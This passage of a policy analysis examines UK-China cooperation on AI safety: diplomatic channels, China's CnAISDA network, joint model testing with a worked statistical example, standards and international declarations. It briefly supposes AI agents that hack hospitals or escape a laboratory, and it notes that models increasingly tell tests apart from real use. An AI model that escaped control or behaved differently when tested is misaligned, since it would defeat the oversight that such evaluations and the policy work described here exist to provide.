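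The Cyber Dialogue could still be the most useful channel in some AI emergencies. If an AI agent running on servers in China broke into British hospitals' computer systems, the first officials to notice would see what looked like an ordinary intrusion, and they might not learn for days whether a person or a model was behind it. They would want to reach security officials in Beijing before then. The dialogue would be less suitable if a model deceived its developer without breaking into anything.

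Keir Starmer met China's premier, Li Qiang, in Beijing on 30 January. The UK government's account, *PM meeting with Chinese Premier Li Qiang* (2026), covers trade, services, national security and climate change, but not AI. The most specific results of the visit were visa-free travel for Britons and a halving of Chinese tariffs on whisky. The leaders also agreed on a "long-term and consistent comprehensive strategic partnership", which may or may not cover AI safety.

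AI came up again on 2 June, when the foreign ministers, Wang Yi and Yvette Cooper, held the 11th Strategic Dialogue in Beijing. The two governments had revived this forum in February 2025, seven years after its last meeting, according to Alliance News' *UK and China revive stalled talks during foreign ministers' meeting* (2025). Cooper named AI as one of the fields in which Britain would deepen cooperation, along with trade, finance, energy and climate change, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The 11th China-UK Strategic Dialogue Held in Beijing* (2026). In the same account, Wang does not mention AI, but he asks Britain to "define security boundaries in a reasonable way", which is a complaint about security policy, not AI law.

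Cooper then went to Shenzhen for a programme on science and technology, according to Global Times' *China hopes for sound atmosphere to boost China-UK ties, deepen cooperation* (2026). Liu, an AI researcher in the city, took part in a discussion with her. The Chinese ministry reports no agreement on AI from the dialogue, and the phrase "cooperation in artificial intelligence" could refer equally to software sales or accident prevention.

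### Contact under Burnham

Andy Burnham's call with Xi on 8 September 2026 was their first publicly known conversation since Burnham became prime minister. In China's account, Xi described both countries as major technology powers that should cooperate more, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi tells UK's Burnham they have more common interests than differences*. Burnham's office listed the disputes he had raised, but also recorded a commitment to a long-term partnership and to practical cooperation on shared global challenges, as the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *Burnham aborda con Xi una "cooperación pragmática" en asuntos económicos* (2026) reports. Neither account, as these newspapers report it, mentions AI. Two weeks later, Burnham used a UN speech to announce an AI defence partnership with the United States, according to Stan (2026), *'Rise to this moment'*.

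Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, made the most specific British proposal for work with China in a speech in Doha on 5 December. Wickham reports in *UK MI6 chief urges crisis hotlines to address 'unprecedented' AI danger* that she said the two sides need not agree on everything but could agree on "crisis hotlines and incident reporting, testing and evaluation". It was only her second public speech in the job, according to *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026). Her support matters because one might expect an intelligence service to object to such contact.

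Europeans TODAY's *Why MI6's chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (2026) reports that she announced no agreement with Beijing. Her appeal suggests that existing channels, including the Cyber Dialogue, do not yet provide what she wants. A hotline would not require changes to either country's AI law, though incident reporting might.

### How China built a counterpart

Before 2025, AISI had no official Chinese counterpart. In January 2025, Lord St John of Bletso asked about AI governance during a debate on economic talks with China. A Treasury minister replied in HM Treasury's *FST letter on AI governance* that AISI had strong links with overseas institutes, and gave its agreement with the American one as an example. British diplomats could discuss AI governance with academics in Beijing. In July 2024, a Foreign Office delegation visited Tsinghua University and met Xue Lan, dean of its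 Institute for AI International Governance, according to the institute's *Delegation from UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2024).

Xue later helped build CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues reconstructed its origins for the Carnegie Endowment from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents. They trace the idea to the Bletchley summit, where Britain and the United States announced their own institutes. At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, several Chinese panellists were enthusiastic about creating a Chinese institute. The following month, the Communist Party's leaders set the goal of creating an AI safety supervision system, without saying which risks it should cover.

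Several groups then competed to become China's national institute. New institutes appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent the national one. The role eventually went to a network, so the government did not have to choose a single winner. The network debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the AI summit in Paris.

The network's members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Shanghai AI Laboratory and two bodies under the industry ministry. One of the two is CAICT, the research institute that publishes safety benchmarks. The other, the China Center for Information Industry Development, had done little on AI safety and may be there to provide administrative support or represent industry. Part of the center's work serves the military industry, and the United States has put BAAI on an export blacklist. A British security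 officer would probably ask about both, so approaching the network could be harder to approve than approaching one of its universities.

CnAISDA's prominent supporters have better access to China's leadership than its modest structure suggests. Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Xi has praised him in a public letter. Xue advises the State Council. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, announced the network in Paris and wrote that it had government support. Singer and colleagues find her claim credible but could not establish which ministry gave the support. They suggest it may have been the economic planning agency, which also sent officials to the May 2025 dialogue.

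According to a June 2025 account, the Chinese body's main job was to represent China abroad and advise the government. It did not test models itself and seemed to have no staff, research team or budget of its own. Its website was only in English, and its telephone number was at Tsinghua. AISI had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. In her Doha speech, Metreweli put AISI's yearly budget at £80 million, according to the Hungarian site Infostart's *A brit titkosszolgálat feje az MI miatt aggódik* (2026).

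The two bodies are more alike in their stated aims than in their resources. At its launch, CnAISDA proposed that safety institutes share best practice and that scientists and governments agree on early warning thresholds for models that could cause a catastrophe. It wanted the UN to be the central forum, but did not make a UN agreement a condition for cooperation between institutes.

### Who does AISI's jobs in China

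Four months before the launch, Elmgren and Guest searched public sources for government-linked Chinese bodies that did the same work as the British and American institutes. Their paper, *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* (2024), found the work spread among five main candidates. The table also shows what has changed since.

| Job | Main Chinese bodies in 2024 | Examples of their work | Since then |
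|---|---|---|---|
| Research and testing | CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory | CAICT's testing platform covers gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality". The laboratory's SALAD-Bench covers help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. | Both have joined CnAISDA, which leaves testing to its members. |
| Standards | TC260 | A standard for testing what generative AI produces, and a voluntary risk framework | TC260 has published two more versions of the framework. |
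| International cooperation | Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and BAAI | Conferences and unofficial talks with foreign experts | CnAISDA represents China among safety institutes. |

Some of this testing is closer to AISI's interests than the official categories suggest. One benchmark on CAICT's platform apparently checks whether a model appeals for rights of its own, which Elmgren and Guest link to fears of an AI takeover. But the quality of Chinese evaluations is sometimes unclear, according to Singer and colleagues, so AISI would need to see how a test works before relying on its scores.

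Diplomats now have a more obvious contact in Sun Xiaobo, who by July 2026 had become the Chinese foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, 2026). He can arrange a meeting, but he would have to ask the CAC for a company's filing and a laboratory for an explanation of its tests.

CnAISDA could save AISI from working this out each time. For example, a British scientist who wanted to compare tests for biological weapons could ask the network for an introduction to Shanghai AI Laboratory. Singer and colleagues call it a possible "docking point" for foreign partners. The network is less useful if the scientist needs an answer that binds the Chinese government, because it cannot order a ministry, or even its own members, to cooperate.

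### Regulation or organisation?

Britain has one institute and China has a network, but this difference has little to do with their AI rules. Canada, France and India, like China, gave the job to groups of existing institutions, while the United States and Britain created new government bodies. France is subject to the EU's general AI law and Canada has no such law, yet they chose the same structure. Rivalry between Chinese institutions that all wanted the title is a good explanation for China's choice.

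Regulation may help explain why the two bodies have different roles. British ministers needed AISI partly because no regulator had the power or expertise to examine frontier models. China's regulator, the CAC, already saw test results in companies' filings before launch, so China had less need for a separate institute that asked companies for access. This may be one reason CnAISDA has no testing role of its own. But the filings have mostly concerned content, and a government worried about biological weapons could still have wanted a specialist tester.

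If Britain copied China's filing system, Chinese scientists could find it harder to identify the right British counterpart, because the new filing authority would be one more office to approach.

A comparison of China and the United States supports the organisational explanation. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that their dialogue suffers from a practical problem as well as from mistrust. Neither government has a single institution with both the ability to test models and authority over national security. In China, power over AI is spread among the CAC, several ministries, the security services and the army. Britain is better placed because AISI has the technical staff and now sits in the Cabinet Office. A British delegation could bring testers and security officials from one department, while China would have to draw them from several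 organisations.

The mismatch slows cooperation but doesn't make it impossible. Singapore has worked with BAAI on adversarial testing, and AISI has approached Chinese organisations, according to Singer and colleagues.

### Singer's advice to Britain

Scott Singer had made the case for direct engagement in October 2024, as the then foreign secretary, David Lammy, set off for China. In Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, he took three proposals from a joint statement by Chinese and Western scientists:

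- The two countries should consider emergency agreements, with a way to bring their AI safety authorities together and a minimum set of preparations.
- They should consider a safety assurance framework, under which developers would stop work on models that reached a certain level of risk.
- They should fund independent research into verification, so that outsiders can check the safety tests that developers run on their own models.

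Singer chose these because he thought they could work between governments that do not trust each other. None requires either side to reveal what its best models can do. He also argued that Britain should not help China apply rules that make AI reflect "core socialist values", and that it should check each technical exchange to make sure it would not improve Chinese AI. He thought Britain already had the expertise for those checks.

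The Beijing dialogue took place within seven months of his general advice to talk to China about AI. His advice may not have prompted it, since Sun and Lillie had already discussed AI a month before he wrote. There has been partial progress at best on his first proposal. The Cyber Dialogue may help in an emergency that involves hacking, but the two governments have announced no AI emergency agreement, and Metreweli was still asking for hotlines two years later. There is no sign of the second proposal in the governments' published accounts. AISI funds safety research through its Alignment Project, but the governments have announced no joint fund for verification.

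Verification seems the best of the three to try first. A framework that requires developers to stop work would need legal powers that Britain lacks, and the two governments would have to agree on how much risk to accept. Research on how to check a test could begin with models that anyone can download. This research would also help with the framework later, because neither government has much reason to restrain its own companies if it cannot tell whether the other has done the same.

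By 2025 Singer had become more doubtful about formal agreements. In the Carnegie study, he, Elmgren and Guest suggest that foreigners may achieve more by creating conditions in which China adopts shared technical ideas for its own reasons. Their example is the safety commitments that seventeen Chinese companies signed through a domestic industry alliance, after developers elsewhere had made similar promises at the Seoul summit. On this view, a direct link between AISI and CnAISDA is useful mainly for sharing ideas, and the two countries can keep different rules.

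### Contacts for a crisis

Diplomats argue that even talks with few results build relationships that can be useful later. Sun's career gives this argument some support. He led the arms control consultations in 2024 and the AI dialogue in 2025, then took charge of AI at his ministry. If a British official called him about a runaway AI agent, he would be more likely to believe someone he had met than a stranger.

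Britain has been less consistent. Since the Beijing dialogue it has changed its prime minister and broken up its science department. By September 2026 the AI minister worked across the Cabinet Office and a business and science department, according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). A Chinese official with a contact list from May 2025 would have to replace several entries, and regular meetings are useful if only because they keep such lists up to date.

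Sceptics can point out that little followed the 2025 dialogue. Both countries' science ministries attended, yet six months later their ministers left AI off the list of fields for joint research. A year later, AI appeared only as an item in a list of fields for cooperation. Britain and China have announced nothing comparable to the US-China channel for AI incidents. Talks can also serve purposes other than safety. Singer and colleagues think Beijing backed CnAISDA largely because it wanted a place in global discussions.

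The best reply to the sceptics is that officials may do useful work in private. The public knows about the Cyber Dialogue only because someone told a reporter, and there may be other undisclosed arrangements. But secrecy prevents defenders from showing that the talks work. On the public evidence, the sceptics are right about what the dialogue has produced so far. That is a reason to ask more of the next meeting rather than cancel it, since a meeting takes only a few days of officials' time and a single misread incident could do far more harm than losing that time.

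The two governments could start by exchanging phone numbers for offices staffed at night, then run a drill. A British duty officer might report that a fictional AI agent had escaped from a laboratory in Shanghai, and time how long it took to reach someone in Beijing who could have the servers shut down. If it took nine hours, both governments would learn about a delay that they could not have discovered by issuing a joint statement. Because the incident would be fictional, no company's secrets would leave either country, and neither government would need a new law.

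## Shared science, joint testing and technical standards

Scientists do not need the same laws to compare tests of AI models. They do have to agree on more than they would for a drill, which requires little beyond a telephone number and a script.

Harmonisation means two countries adopt the same rules. Under mutual recognition, they keep different rules but each accepts the other's approvals, so a product approved in one can be sold in the other. Interoperability requires less than either, because each country only has to be able to use the other's results or procedures.

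Harmonising chatbot rules would require Britain to copy the CAC's filing requirement or China to drop it. Mutual recognition would let a British chatbot launch in China on the basis of a British approval, but Britain issues no such approvals. Interoperability would require a Chinese laboratory to tell AISI how it had tested a chatbot, in enough detail for AISI to rely on the score. The two governments could still act on the score differently.

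Joint testing needs only interoperability, and only in the model version, tasks, conditions and scoring used for the test. Mutual recognition would mainly help companies that want to avoid testing twice. Harmonisation matters most for binding agreements, but even then two governments may need to match only one duty, such as reporting serious incidents.

### Which research rivals can share

Security officials may object to a joint project even if no AI rule hinders it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines what those officials might reasonably fear.

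One fear is that safety research can also make models more capable, as happened when developers began training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. The paper rates this risk separately for progress that benefits everyone and progress that helps a rival catch up. Officials may also fear exposing sensitive information, since researchers who estimate what an AI hacker could do to a country's networks need to know where those networks are weak. And a partner could use the project to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

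| Research area | Advances AI generally | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (checking claims about AI systems) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols (agreed procedures and definitions) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure (shared computers and software) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
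| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are easier for rivals to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations. Their ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and cover only the risks of cooperation, so the safest subject may not be the most useful. Several of them work for the Safe AI Forum or an Oxford institute, which together organise meetings between Western and Chinese scientists, so they probably already favour cooperation.

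The paper also includes figures on American researchers' foreign co-authors on AI safety papers. China overtook Britain as the most frequent foreign partner in 2017 and stayed ahead, although most American papers had no foreign co-author. Political rivalry evidently did not stop scientists from writing papers together. But the figures stop before 2023, so they cannot show what happened after China's Interim Measures took effect. They also exclude papers that British and Chinese scientists wrote without an American.

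### The ranking in practice

Verification means confirming a claim someone has already made. If a Shanghai laboratory says it trained a model on a particular dataset, a verifier checks whether that is true without trying to discover everything else about the model. Rivals have accepted such limited inspection before. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let each other's aircraft observe their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each side knew in advance how much the other could see.

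AI does not yet have an equivalent of those sensors. According to Bucknall and colleagues, methods for proving that a language model meets a specification are severely underdeveloped. Methods for checking how much computing power a developer has used are also at an early stage. British and Chinese teams could work on both in public and pay rewards to anyone who finds a backdoor. This research carries little risk, but governments cannot base an agreement on these methods until they work.

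Protocols have the lowest ratings because they codify what both sides already know. An agreed definition of an AI incident, for example, reveals nothing about anyone's model. The ratings don't reflect how slow and political such work can be, though Bucknall and colleagues do warn that politics may distort protocols more than other research. The international network of safety institutes began in November 2024 and took until July 2026 to finish its first guidance on testing, although most of its members are allies. America's institute will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, according to its parent agency, NIST (2026).

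Their caution about evaluations is much more justified for tests of dangerous capabilities than for other tests. The techniques testers use to get the best performance from a model can also help developers, some of whom have built the instruction to "think step by step" into their products. But much of this knowledge is now public. Any Chinese laboratory can download NAAIMES's guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which includes advice on drawing out a model's abilities.

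The test material is harder to share. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's safety institute argues testers should be open about their methods but withhold chemical, biological and cyber test questions. Institutes in allied countries face this problem too. Chinese researchers have published some of their work on dangerous capabilities. According to Concordia AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners built PACEbench, which has models attack several connected machines protected by real defences. This setup resembles AISI's simulated networks, so the two institutes could compare conclusions without sharing their questions.

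A project's specific subject therefore seems a better guide to its risk than its research area. It would be safer for British and Chinese scientists to test a model together for biased answers in Mandarin than to design tamper-proof chips, even though the first project is evaluation and the second is verification.

### Scientists who already work together

The governments at Bletchley commissioned the International AI Safety Report to summarise the evidence on AI risks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report, and AISI staff help run its secretariat. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and organisations commented on the text. The report names China and Britain among the nominating countries, but not the United States. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University were senior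 advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers. For the first edition, China nominated Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety expert advisory panel members*.

The report finds that testing before release has become less reliable because models can more often distinguish a test from real use. Experts from countries with different rules were able to agree on the text because it recommends no policy and endorses no regulatory approach. It includes rules as part of the evidence, and China Daily noted that it describes version 2.0 of TC260's framework and the safety commitments of 17 Chinese companies.

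The second edition also covers fewer subjects. The first discussed bias, privacy and copyright, but the second concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI, partly to complement the work of a new UN panel. Leaving out privacy made agreement easier, because it was the one risk on which the 2024 comparison of Chinese and American documents found only weak overlap. The companies that reviewed the text include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but none of China's leading developers. The report is therefore better evidence of cooperation between academics than between developers.

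Bengio, Yao and Zhang also founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. These are Track 2 dialogues, in which experts take part without formally representing their governments. Scientists have met in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and, from 17 to 19 April 2026, at the Royal Society in London, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). In 2024, scientists at the Beijing meeting recommended red lines for AI development, and those at the Venice meeting called AI safety a "global public good", according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

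In London, the participants warned that people with little technical skill would have some of the hacking abilities of states within a year, and that biological misuse would soon follow. They urged governments to coordinate prevention, improve the safeguards on frontier models and build the capacity to test them, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The participants did not need a regulator's approval to sign, and visitors to Britain do not need an ATAS certificate to attend a conference. They would need these permissions to turn a recommendation into a joint laboratory project or a duty on developers.

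The Singapore Consensus focuses more narrowly on identifying the research problems that most need money and attention. Singapore convened scientists in April 2025 and again in May 2026. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) updates the earlier list to reflect the spread of AI agents and the growth of misuse. British and Chinese funders can both use such a list, whatever their countries' AI laws. But they may not fund the same project, since the two countries' science ministers left AI off their list of joint research fields.

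Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge link the two countries more directly. They launched a research network on AI development and governance, AIR Net (2025), and in November of that year led a report for the World Internet Conference with contributions from about 40 experts. According to Concordia AI, they observed that only a few countries take part in cross-border tests of frontier models, and proposed shared testing platforms and procedures for halting risky experiments in an emergency. This means an academic at a British university co-led work on frontier safety for a conference organised by the CAC, China's main AI regulator. However, the official summaries of the main sessions barely mentioned AI, which suggests that the report had little influence on the politicians there.

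The same few people appear in most of these projects. Bengio, for example, also co-wrote the 2025 paper on research areas. They know and trust one another, which helps, but cooperation would suffer if even two or three of them retired or could no longer travel.

### Ten institutes without China

The government institutes have their own network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China is not among its ten members, which are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Britain is the coordinator for 2026, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

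The network has published three joint tests. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one open-weight model on public questions. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a second exercise, in which members tested safeguards in languages including Mandarin and Cantonese. No mainland Chinese institute took part.

The third and largest exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Britain led the hacking tests, which it ran with Australia and the EU's AI Office. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the three first agreed on a common set-up, with ten attempts at each task, and then changed one condition at a time. They found that doubling the amount of text an agent could process produced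 almost no extra successes. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the aim was to learn how to test agents rather than to judge particular models.

Britain and the EU ran the same hacking tests despite their different AI laws, and the network's guidance works under both systems. The guidance notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, while a British tester can follow the same advice voluntarily. China's binding AI rules are therefore probably not what keeps it out of the network.

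The guidance covers automated tests of what a model can do, but not tests of agents, safeguards or how much a model helps a human attacker, although many of its recommendations also apply to agents. The omitted tests are the most relevant to AISI's worries about hacking and biological weapons, and even close partners have not yet written down common methods for them.

Membership would not necessarily make a Chinese institute an equal partner. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that the institutes in charge of the three exercises also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, began by labelling results and later designed tasks on fraud, but there is no record of it running a model. A country can thus contribute to a test without controlling how it is done or being able to repeat it.

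A Chinese institute would be in a stronger position than Kenya's, because China has its own frontier developers and computing power. It would also have less reason to accept a role translating other people's questions. AISI could avoid the issue by working with a Chinese institute outside the network, which would not require the consent of the other nine members. The two institutes could follow the published guidance, run the same public tests and exchange the records.

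### Two laboratories test one model

Suppose AISI and a Chinese laboratory each download the same open-weight model and have it try 100 times to break into a simulated network. The model succeeds in 30% of AISI's attempts and 42% of the laboratory's. They should work out whether chance could explain the 12-point gap before either doubts the other's competence.

The standard error of the difference shows how much the gap would typically vary if they repeated the whole exercise. For success rates p₁ and p₂, and n attempts by each institute, it is

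√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

With these figures,

√[(0.30 × 0.70)/100 + (0.42 × 0.58)/100] ≈ 0.067,

or 6.7 percentage points. The gap is about 1.8 standard errors. If the model's true success rate were the same in both laboratories, a gap at least this large would still appear in about one comparison in 13, so chance could explain it.

Now suppose that each institute makes 400 attempts and gets the same percentages. Four times as many attempts halve the standard error to about 3.4 points, so the gap is about 3.6 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 2,000 comparisons, so the institutes should look for another cause.

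They could have calculated in advance that 100 attempts were too few. By the usual statistical standard, each needs about 250 to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size. NAAIMES recommends doing this calculation before a test and reporting the uncertainty afterwards. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent. Also, because 400 attempts at one task measure only how well the model does that task, they don't establish how good it is at hacking in general.

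With 400 attempts each, AISI has recorded 120 successes and the laboratory 168. They compare their records and find three differences:

- The laboratory counted 12 attempts in which the model entered the network but did not reach its target. Under AISI's stricter scoring, the laboratory's total falls to 156, or 39%.
- The laboratory had told the model to make a plan before acting. When AISI repeats its test with that prompt, its rate rises from 30% to 35%.
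- The laboratory had given the model a tool for scanning networks. When AISI adds the tool as well, its rate rises to 39%.

The gap has disappeared, although neither institute made a mistake. AISI had measured what the model does with little help, and the laboratory had measured what it does with more. The second figure is more useful for judging danger, because a real attacker would use the better prompt and the tool. (In practice, the order of the changes can matter, since a plan may help only if the model has the tools to carry it out.)

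In the 2024 exercise, institutes got different scores for the same model. On school mathematics problems, Singapore's first score was 89.9%, while the American institute's was 96.4%. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reports that the teams shared their code and records and traced the difference to how the software extracted the model's answers and to limits on the length of its reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. On a reading test, the institutes deliberately used different prompts, and the model scored 73.3 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States.

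Scoring is harder still for agents. Seah and colleagues counted a harmful task as a safety failure even if the agent completed only part of it, as the Chinese laboratory does in the example. One automated judge disagreed with human judges about 23% of the time, and another about 28%. Two institutes using different automated judges could therefore report different success rates for identical behaviour. NAAIMES adds that the same model can perform differently depending on who hosts it, for instance if the host has compressed the weights to save money.

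None of these differences comes from AI regulation, but security law could make them harder to resolve. The three institutes corrected Singapore's score by exchanging code and transcripts. The transcript of a successful attack may contain a working method for breaking into real systems, so AISI might need an export licence to send it to Shanghai. The partners could first compare transcripts from harmless practice tasks that use the same prompts, tools and scoring. That would reveal most differences in set-up, though perhaps not a flaw that appears only in the dangerous task.

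### Formal standards

Two institutes can agree on a method in a few weeks of calls, but companies and regulators often want formal standards. The main body that sets them is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a joint committee of two private organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Countries take part through their national standards bodies, each with an equal vote, and both Britain and China are members. The committee has produced standards on terminology, risk management and the robustness of neural networks, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024).

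Its standards are voluntary, so countries can agree on them without changing their laws. But the work is slow, and members typically revise a standard only every five years. AISI found that the length of cyber tasks frontier models can complete was doubling every five months. At that rate, it would double 12 times between revisions. A standard for documenting tests might last five years, but a standard set of test tasks would be useless well before then.

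Differences between national rules matter more once governments refer to a standard in law. Under World Trade Organization rules, countries are supposed to use international standards instead of domestic ones that favour their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues point out that this has let China take standards that Chinese firms had promoted at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and impose them on foreign companies. They consider such cases exceptional, but a British negotiator might still examine a Chinese proposal for commercial advantage as well as technical merit.

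Fort proposes that different groups of countries write different standards. A group that includes the United States, China and allies such as Britain could agree on how to respond to and recover from incidents, because this would build trust and set a minimum level of safety. A worldwide group could share methods for interpreting what happens inside a model. She would leave safety thresholds to like-minded countries, because a threshold depends on how much risk a society will accept.

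### Shared methods and separate thresholds

Her last suggestion supports an objection to all the institutes' joint work. If Britain and China use the same methods but different thresholds, agreeing on a test result may not change any decisions. The network's guidance explicitly leaves out how to interpret results. Suppose both countries accept the figure of 39%, but China delays any model that succeeds more than 25% of the time and Britain delays only those above 50%. China then delays the model and Britain does not, as they would have done with their original figures of 42% and 30%.

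But suppose that Britain's threshold is 35%. Ministers would then have reason to act on AISI's corrected result, but not on its first one. The comparison with the Chinese laboratory would have changed a British decision, even though the two governments never discussed a common threshold. Better measurement helps any government whose first estimate was on the wrong side of its own threshold.

This reply works only if a government has a threshold and the power to act on it. AISI cannot block a launch, so even a clear result may have no effect unless the developer chooses to respond. The French member of the network advises testers to specify beforehand which decision a test will inform and which results would change it. AISI and a Chinese partner could each write this down before a joint test. Their answers need not match, but each would learn whether the other intended to act on the result.

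The objection is much stronger against a binding agreement. If two governments promise to hold back dangerous models, but one considers a model dangerous at a 25% success rate and the other at 50%, the promise will cause disputes. A common threshold alone would not be enough. If both governments adopted a 35% limit but kept their original test set-ups, the same model would pass in London at 30% and fail in Shanghai at 42%.

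## Summits, the United Nations, the G20 and the World AI Cooperation Organization

If Britain and China ever negotiate common thresholds, they will probably do so in a forum with other governments, because American companies develop many of the models concerned. Such agreements can suit countries with different rules because they can set a goal and let each state choose its own legal means of meeting it. International lawyers call this an obligation of result. For example, to make developers report escaped AI agents, Britain could pass an Act of Parliament and the CAC could issue a departmental rule.

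### Who signed what

The table compares six international texts. The American column helps to show whether Britain's choices followed its own law or its ally.

| Text | Main content | Britain | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Identify shared risks and build a common scientific understanding of them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Work towards thresholds for severe risks | Yes | No | Yes |
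| Paris statement, February 2025 | Make AI inclusive and sustainable | No | Yes | No |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Cooperate through voluntary measures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G20 ministers' statement, 2 September 2026 | Promote innovation and leave policy to each state | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September 2026 | Test models before release, share incident reports and explore a new institution | Not at launch | Not at launch | Not at launch |

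About 60 countries signed the Paris statement, but Britain refused. A British government spokesperson said ministers agreed with much of it, but that it offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. Britain signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit. Downing Street denied that it was following the United States, but Rachovitsa reads the refusal as a turn towards American priorities. Neither explanation concerns differences between British and Chinese AI rules, and the government's stated objection was not that the statement would force Britain to change its law.

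The September 2026 Call is a better test because its signatories asked for more. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission urged companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment. They also asked governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain thresholds. Hindustan Times notes that France was missing too, and that the Call is not binding.

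Britain had probably still not signed three weeks later. When the Cabinet Office announced its renewed partnership with Canada on 13 October, it listed both countries' recent work on AI security. It credited Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, with signing the Call, and Burnham with his plan for the G20.

Timing may be one reason. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham was due to meet Donald Trump the day after the launch and intended to reassure him that Britain would take a measured approach. He was also about to announce his own British initiative. He probably had no deep objection to the Call's contents, since two of the guardrails he proposed in November, prompt incident reports and independent checks on developers, closely resemble its demands. China and the United States also had a separate track, as their officials had met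 on 20 September and promised further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

Domestic regulation explains little of this record. Britain had no frontier AI law between 2023 and 2026, and China's Interim Measures were in force throughout. Because this difference did not change, it cannot by itself explain why the two countries took the same position on four texts and opposite positions on two.

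Even for the Call, which demands the most of national law among the six texts, existing law is a poor guide to who signed. Canada signed without a general AI law and the European Commission signed with one, while China, which already requires assessments before launch, did not sign. Britain made the same choice as the United States on all six texts. This fits Rachovitsa's explanation better, but six texts are too few to prove it, and the two allies may simply have had similar interests.

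### A G20 text for any legal system

The statement that G20 ministers agreed in North Carolina on 2 September shows how governments with different rules can sign the same document. The ministers endorsed American proposals called the Carolina Principles, favoured applying existing sector-specific rules "where appropriate", and called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies". This is close to British policy, but China, which has binding rules written for AI, also signed.

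In the published principles, G20 ministers agreed to focus new regulation on problems that existing frameworks cannot address, so a Chinese official could say that chatbots are such a problem. *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*, a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, describes the principles more strongly, as urging countries not to create new AI regulators. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the principles could be applied "within any legal system", according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026).

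A text compatible with any legal system requires very little of the countries that sign it. China's signature is therefore good evidence that regulatory differences don't prevent joint declarations, but almost no evidence about whether they would prevent the G20 from agreeing on a binding obligation.

### Burnham's plan and the lesson of 2008

In his UN speech on 22 September, Burnham recalled that the G20 had formed small working groups during the 2008 financial crisis to agree on principles that each country then put into practice, ABC Color reports. He argued that this method had worked and could work for frontier AI.

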